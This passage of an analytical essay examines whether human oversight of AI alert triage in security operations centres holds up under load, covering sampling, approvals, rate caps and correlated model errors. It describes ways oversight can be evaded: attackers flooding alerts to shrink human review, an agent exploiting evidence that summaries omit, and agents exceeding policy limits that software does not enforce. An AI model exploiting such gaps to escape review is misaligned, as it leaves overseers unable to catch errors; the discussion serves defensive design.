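During a routine communications session, workload is low and exposure is high, so the system would show the technician more alerts. While the crew is evading a torpedo without outside communications, the system would hold back less important alerts. It could handle an alert itself and keep a record, ask the technician to check either the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning or all of the reasoning, or send the alert to specialists on shore if the submarine can reach them.

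Conklin and colleagues give no test results for this proposal. They say the thresholds still need calibration and call their central claim "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result." It is not yet known whether these measurements predict how well a person reviews alerts.

In a SOC, the capacity to review alerts can shrink as traffic grows, which is worse than merely failing to keep up. If a major incident takes four of the twelve analysts away from the queue, the other eight can review only 144 alerts a day instead of 216, and an intruder may be setting off alerts at the same time.

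Constant hostile traffic could also cause problems for the proposal. Conklin and colleagues exclude some signals from the workload estimate because attackers could influence them, but they include alert volume in the capacity estimate. If more alerts lower that estimate, an attacker could flood the system to make it show the technician fewer alerts. The design also relies on calm periods, when the technician reviews more alerts and stays in practice, and constant attacks would leave fewer of these periods. The system would still force occasional reviews and keep a record of every alert it hid. Badlani similarly recommends that SOC analysts receive a representative sample of the alerts that software has triaged, as well as the hardest cases.

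### Whether AI assistance adds capacity

An AI assistant that cut the average review from 20 minutes to two would let the same twelve analysts handle 2,160 alerts a day. Whether this refutes the premise that attention can't grow depends on what the analysts used to do in the other 18 minutes.

An assistant that takes over routine work, such as finding out who owns the Madrid address behind a login and copying records between screens, saves the analyst time and leaves the decision with her. If it also takes over working out which facts matter, it does part of the judging and she reads the result. If its summary shows who owns the address but omits the authenticator app that someone registered two minutes after the login, she could read the summary carefully and still close the alert.

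A recommendation can contain even more of the decision than a summary does. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) ran two detection models on a public dataset of network traffic and simulated three ways of showing the results to an analyst. They recommend a display that corrects the model's confidence score and weighs how bad each error would be, as in the earlier decision about disabling an account. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, this display advises escalation at a probability of about 9% or more. They criticize an arrangement in which the simulated analyst sees an uncorrected score and escalates only at 70% or more.

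Chowdhury and Tanvir report that the poorly designed display led to significantly more missed attacks. But the study was a simulation with no human participants, and the result follows almost directly from the rule they assumed, because anyone with a 70% threshold for acting will miss more attacks than someone with a 9% threshold. The simulation is more useful for showing who makes the decision. If an analyst follows the display's advice, whoever estimated the two costs has already decided most of her cases.

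Even so, a shallower review can add protection. Suppose software has reached 2,160 verdicts, of which 20 are wrong. Without summaries, analysts check 216 at random and catch 90% of the errors they encounter, or about two. With summaries, they check all 2,160 and find ten errors even if they catch only half. Under these assumptions, summaries help as long as analysts using them catch more than 9% of the errors.

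But the ten errors they miss may have a common cause, such as a kind of evidence that the summaries always omit. An agent that found this gap could exploit it repeatedly, and adding more analysts who read the same summaries wouldn't help. AI assistance increases human capacity to the extent that analysts can find mistakes in what the assistant shows them. A SOC can test whether they find them by planting errors both in the verdicts and in the evidence that the summaries omit.

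### What overloaded reviewers do

Conklin and colleagues expect chronically overloaded operators either to stop using the display or to approve whatever the system proposes. The interviews with analysts, Bono's trial and Anthropic's experiment give some support for both outcomes, but none of them increased the workload of trained SOC analysts and measured how their reviews changed.

An overloaded team can also review 216 alerts as carefully as before and record the other 2,784 as unreviewed. If software ranks the alerts well enough to put 80% of the real attacks in the top 216, the analysts will see those attacks while reading only 7% of the alerts.

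This works only if managers accept a daily report listing 2,784 unreviewed alerts, some of which may later turn out to be attacks. A SOC that judges analysts by tickets closed encourages them to close all 3,000 instead, as does a customer or auditor who expects a person to check every alert. The last premise is therefore partly a prediction about managers. If they insist that twelve analysts complete 3,000 reviews a day, the analysts will probably do it by spending 86 seconds on each alert.

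## Whether oversight can survive the loss of case-by-case review

Suppose the twelve analysts fall permanently behind, and software closes 30,000 alerts a day without them. The last step of the argument is that their oversight is then ceremonial, because people who don't judge a case have no control over its outcome.

Human oversight doesn't require reviewing every alert. A food inspector doesn't open every can but can still shut down the factory. A manager can change what software does with thousands of alerts by rewriting one rule. People can also check a sample of the software's verdicts, keep some decisions for themselves and limit its actions.

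Oversight without case-by-case review gives up protection for the individual case, so whether it is good enough depends on which errors it finds and how quickly.

### Governing by rule

A manager can decide how much evidence the software needs before it closes an alert. Chowdhury and Tanvir's 9% threshold for escalation follows from counting a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm. A manager who counts it as 50 times as bad would lower the threshold to about 2%. That change affects every later alert, so the manager has much more influence than an analyst who overrules one verdict.

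A rule can also have no effect. Chowdhury and Tanvir add a safety rule that escalates alerts with a probability between 45% and 55%, which they consider highly uncertain, even if they fall below the threshold. But with a threshold of 9%, the software already escalates all of these alerts, so the rule never changes a decision. A SOC could discover this by running old alerts with and without the rule and counting the verdicts that change.

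Rules can also require a more thorough investigation before the software closes an alert, since nobody may look at it again. AI agents don't necessarily do this on their own. Tsegai and colleagues found that four of the five common methods they tested retrieved less evidence before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. One method averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation.

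The main weakness of rules is that people write them for situations they can imagine. A rule that closes every alert about the company's own vulnerability scanner saves a lot of work, but it would also close the alerts caused by an intruder who had taken over the scanner. Ndichu and colleagues warn that analysts who face long streams of unimportant alerts resort to blanket suppression rules, which leave blind spots that skilled attackers can exploit.

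Rules also don't cover AI that analysts use on their own initiative. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) reports that 79% of SOCs use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

### Checking a sample

People can review a random sample of cases to look for mistakes that the rules didn't anticipate. *How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) describes how the security company Expel did this with its analysts' work. On a typical day, the analysts judged about 500 alerts. An inspector drew 20 of them at random and compared each with a check sheet, and the day's work failed if the sample contained more than four defects. Expel took the method from ISO 2859-1, an international standard for inspecting batches of goods.

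This test can only catch widespread problems. If analysts handled 10% of alerts badly, with one defect in each, the sample would still pass on about 96% of days. At 20%, it would pass on about 63% of days. The test did help Expel find some widespread problems. For example, inspectors noticed that analysts investigated Amazon cloud alerts in different ways, so the company automated that work.

*AI Analyses in the SOC* (Bortoluzzi, 2026) describes a similar scheme for AI-written analyses at the Swiss security company InfoGuard. Each week, software picks a random sample of cases, weighted toward critical ones, and reviewers complete a mandatory checklist. The scheme tolerates very few of the worst errors, such as overlooking a serious incident.

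Confirming that such errors are rare takes a large sample. If a share *p* of closures is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen closures are all correct is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a check of *n* closures finds no mistakes, the 95% upper confidence limit for the error rate *p* is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If a reliable reviewer checks 3,000 closures and finds no mistakes, the SOC can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%.

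Even a 0.1% error rate means 30 mistakes a day in a SOC that closes 30,000 alerts daily. If the SOC misses one attack in every 10,000 closures, a sample of 3,000 has about a 74% chance of containing none of those misses.

The table shows what a daily sample of 200 would find on average.

| Share of closures that are wrong | Wrong closures per day | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 2 a day |
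| 0.1% | 30 | 1 every 5 days |
| 0.01% | 3 | 1 every 50 days |

At the lowest rate, the software misses about 150 attacks in the 50 days it takes, on average, to find one of them. There is a 37% chance of finding none in that time, and the wait can be much longer.

Even this assumes that reviewers recognize every error they see. If they catch only 54%, as analysts in Bono's trial did when they saw the agent's "not malicious" verdict, the average wait rises to about 93 days, and finding no errors in a sample of 3,000 would show only that the error rate is below about 0.19%.

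At 20 minutes each, the sample's 200 reviews also take about 67 of the team's 72 hours, which leaves almost no time for the alerts that the software escalates. *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* (Tevet, 2025) says that analysts at Intezer, which sells an AI system for SOCs, review a random 5% of the alerts the system processes. In the example, that would mean reviewing 1,500 alerts a day, which would take 500 hours. Reviews at that rate would find an error that affects one in 10,000 alerts about once a week.

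Drawing more cases from risky groups helps if the SOC knows where the risk is. Suppose two of the three daily missed attacks are among 3,000 alerts about administrators' accounts. If the team draws 150 of its 200 reviews from that group, it finds a missed attack about every ten days instead of every 50. But attacks on ordinary accounts become even harder to find.

If the software missed all 150 attacks because it trusted the same kind of server, an analyst who finds one in a sample can search for the rest and fix the cause. Sampling works best against errors that share a cause, although the intruders may already have achieved their goals by the time the analyst finds the first attack.

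Some schemes also reduce inspections when results are good. ISO, which publishes the standard, presents this as an incentive for quality, together with stricter inspection when problems appear. But if the software misses three attacks a day, about 98% of the daily samples will be clean. The SOC could therefore qualify for lighter inspections because its samples are too small to reveal the problem.

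Combining samples from different days also requires the software to behave consistently. ISO's *Acceptance sampling procedures by attributes* (2017), a standard for very low error rates, allows inspectors to combine samples to estimate a process's quality only when the process is "in statistical control." If a vendor updates its model on the eighth day of a 15-day check, about half the sample comes from software the SOC no longer uses. An attacker who finds a blind spot can raise the error rate overnight, even if the software stays the same.

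### Reserving some decisions for people

A SOC that can't review everything can still require approval for its most serious actions. To identify them, its staff would go through everything the software can do and ask how much harm a mistake would cause and how long it would take to undo. The people who run the affected systems need to take part, as they do when a SOC writes a playbook. Each of these actions also needs a named approver, including at night.

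Hsu and colleagues propose a similar structure for banks. Each AI agent has lists of permitted and prohibited types of action, and its level of autonomy determines when a person must step in. In one of their examples, an agent that monitors trading closes low-scoring alerts by itself but escalates any that involve a restricted security. For agents that need approval for every material action, the approver must see exactly which resource the action will affect.

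If this produces 20 requests a day, spending 20 minutes on each would take less than a tenth of the twelve analysts' combined time.

Such a list of actions requiring approval is likely to shrink, because the delays that approvals cause are easier to notice than the accidents that rejections prevent. After 200 approvals without a rejection, a manager may reasonably wonder why the step exists. But even if all 200 were right, by the rule of three, up to 1.5% of such requests could still be wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for actions on a laptop but not on a payment server. Microsoft's change of default and the habits of experienced Claude Code users both show automation replacing approvals, though neither shows how often SOCs shorten their lists.

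A SOC could resist this by making every exemption expire. Hsu and colleagues would limit how long a claim about an agent's reliability stays valid, and void or narrow it after a major change such as a new model or wider access. A manager who had exempted laptop isolation from approval would then have to justify the exemption again after the vendor replaced the model.

The harder problem is that doing nothing can also have irreversible effects, as when ransomware is spreading from the payment server. While waiting for approval, the software could take a smaller step, such as blocking the server's connection to the backups but letting payments continue. When no such step exists, the server's owner has to decide in advance what the software should do if nobody answers.

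A list of dangerous actions also tends to omit closing an alert, because that seems harmless. A SOC could require a person to approve closing any alert about an administrator's account, as long as there are few enough of these alerts. With 3,000 a day, as in the sampling example, the team would again have too many to review carefully.

### Limiting what the software can do

A limit on automated actions can reduce harm even when no one reviews individual cases. Suppose a company with 2,000 employees lets its software disable at most ten accounts an hour. At 2 a.m., a faulty update makes the software treat every employee as an intruder. If someone notices at 5 a.m., the software has disabled at most 30 accounts. Without the limit, it could have disabled all 2,000 within minutes.

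The most harm that wrongful lockouts can cause is roughly

*k* × *t* × *D*

where *k* is the hourly cap, *t* the number of hours before someone stops the software, and *D* the cost of each wrongful lockout. The SOC doesn't need to know how often the software is wrong to calculate this. It does need someone to notice the problem, so reaching the cap should alert a person immediately.

A cap on how many accounts the software can disable doesn't help much if it disables the ones needed to restore the rest. In Marcio Enriquez's test network, where Microsoft Defender disabled all 18 accounts, a cap of five would have left 13 working, but the administrator's account might still have been one of the five disabled. A separate rule could prohibit the software from disabling the last account that can restore the others.

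A cap also slows the response to a real attack. If an intruder has stolen 200 accounts, disabling them at ten an hour takes 20 hours. An attacker who knew about the cap could exhaust it by setting off alerts on ten unimportant accounts, then use an important one. The SOC could reserve part of the cap for important accounts and let an analyst raise it during an emergency. Raising the cap requires one decision about the whole attack, which a person can make much faster than 200 decisions about individual accounts.

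The cap has to work even if the AI system ignores it. For platforms where staff build their own agents, Hsu and colleagues recommend making prohibited actions "unavailable in software rather than prohibited by policy." An agent instructed to disable no more than ten accounts could still disable more. If the account service blocks the eleventh, the agent cannot exceed the limit unless it can change that service.

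Banstola and colleagues used a stricter limit. Their AI companion could call only a fixed set of read-only tools, so a bad investigation could waste time but couldn't disable anything. It could still produce a misleading report that led an analyst to close the alert for a real attack.

Limits are much better at containing overreaction than at preventing missed attacks. A cap on automated closures would protect against a sudden fault, but it would also send the remaining alerts back to the analysts.

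### Getting an independent second opinion

A second reviewer adds little if she mostly repeats the software's judgment. One remedy is to show analysts the evidence first and reveal the software's verdict only after they have recorded their own. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested this order in pathology. Experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in an image, then saw an AI system's estimate and gave a final answer. On average, their final answers moved about halfway toward the AI's estimate, and the AI's influence seemed stronger under time pressure.

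If an analyst judges an alert first and then moves halfway toward the software's answer, her final answer isn't independent, though it may still be better, since averaging two good estimates often improves them. A SOC should therefore keep her first answer too. If she first calls an alert malicious and then defers to the software, someone else can still examine the disagreement.

The SOC could also hide the verdict from some reviewers. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw no verdicts caught more of the planted attacks but raised more false alarms. If two closures in a sample of 200 are wrong, reviewers with those analysts' error rates would find about 1.7 of them and wrongly flag about 69 harmless alerts. Someone would have to examine all 71 or so flagged alerts, so blind review suits a small sample better than a whole queue.

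Using another AI model is cheaper, but the two may make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two responses was better and compared their answers with trusted labels. The errors of ten model judges had an average correlation of 0.21. The number of independent judges that would provide as much information is approximately

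*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation. Ten judges were therefore worth only about 3.5.

More accurate models had more errors in common. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose two models that check alerts are each wrong in 8% of cases. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.64% of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong in about 4.9%, so the second model would miss roughly three-fifths of the first one's errors.

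Buying the second model from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different companies as between models from Google. Using a different kind of system doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialized decision models, but could not determine the cause.

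Adding weaker models to a group can make its judgments more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six leading ones, the group provided as much information as 3.8 independent judges, up from about 1.9. But its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3%).

Tsegai and colleagues' results show a similar pattern with security alerts, which these tests didn't involve. All five of the original methods missed the same 26 of 225 attack alerts. If their mistakes had been unrelated, their individual error rates imply that at most about nine alerts would have been missed by all five. The methods used the same underlying model, and some attacks were probably harder to recognize, so two different models might do better.

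New evidence may help more than a second opinion on the same evidence. One of the methods reversed 95 verdicts when it reviewed its own work, mostly for the worse, and in 74 of those cases it had found no new records. A second model that searches different logs could find evidence the first one missed.

Expel's *How does SOC quality management balance speed and accuracy?* suggests using AI to grade all of a SOC's work instead of a random sample. That removes the problem of small samples, but the AI may approve errors it is supposed to find, so people would still need to check a random sample of the cases it approves.

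### Whether reviewers keep their skills

All of these checks depend on people who can recognize a mistake. Senior analysts often can because they spent years triaging alerts. If software takes over triage, their successors may never get that practice. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) makes this point about automating entry-level work and quotes Bainbridge's concern that automated systems rely on the skills of former manual operators, which "later generations of operators cannot be expected to have."

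Analysts who stop triaging could plausibly become worse reviewers, but there is little direct evidence that they do. The more informative measurements come from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible growths on a screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found only one study that directly measured a loss of skill. That study, by Budzyń and colleagues, compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after four Polish centers introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

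The study covered 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 procedures, but the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to use AI, so differences between patients or a seasonal change could explain some of the drop.

A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

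| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Inexperienced doctors found significantly more polyps while they used AI. After adjusting for differences such as patients' age, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last periods for either group.

This is good evidence against a large, inevitable loss of skill, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. For experienced doctors, the unadjusted 95% confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish decline. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period.

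A more basic problem with the comparison to a SOC is that these doctors still performed every colonoscopy themselves, with the software's help, so they kept getting practice. An analyst gets no practice on alerts that software closes without her, so her skills could decline more than theirs.

The research firm Gartner (2026) forecasts that 75% of SOC teams will see their basic analysis skills erode by 2030 because they depend too much on automation and AI. Gartner analyst Pete Shoard explains the reasoning behind the same forecast in The Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* (2025). He expects companies to automate to cut costs, training to move away from on-the-job practice, and expertise to concentrate at vendors and outsourcing firms.

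Gartner also forecasts that by 2028, one-third of senior security operations roles will stay vacant for more than a year, according to Security MEA's *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028*. The 75% forecast doesn't specify how much skill a team must lose to count, so it will be hard to check even in 2030.

Rapid7's *AI Is Working in the SOC* (2026), which reports on a survey of 500 security professionals that the company commissioned, also lists eroding skills among the main risks. But only 3% of respondents were threat hunters or incident responders, while 81% were security executives or managers, so the survey is mostly evidence of what managers fear.

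Automation could instead improve analysts' skills by giving them time for harder work. In *Security Predictions 2026*, the software company Splunk argues that agents can handle repetitive tasks and free people to spot deception and weigh risks. This is a prediction, but Banstola and colleagues provide some support for it. In the SOC they studied, analysts spent much of their shifts copying information between browser tabs and only a small part deciding whether alerts were real. An analyst probably loses little skill when software takes over the copying.

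Banstola and colleagues estimate that the companion saved its heaviest users 30% to 50% of their time on each ticket, compared with the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took by hand. If the twelve analysts in the example saved 40%, together they would gain about 29 hours a day. They could spend that time hunting for intruders that the software missed, or their employer could cut almost five jobs and leave the remaining analysts as busy as before.

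The study also can't show whether beginners learn to triage with AI, because the researchers gave the companion only to people who already had good experience at the SOC, which trains student analysts. These analysts could recognize a bad report partly because they had written many themselves.

A SOC can preserve some of this practice on purpose. Security MEA's article recommends regular manual verification as part of training, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff and having dedicated processes to maintain their skills. The random sample could serve both purposes if junior analysts investigated some of the cases without AI and a senior colleague checked their work. But nearly all of those cases would be harmless, so the SOC would also need to include past attacks. If analysts worked through a comparable set of old cases every year without the software's help, the SOC could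 find out whether their skills were declining.
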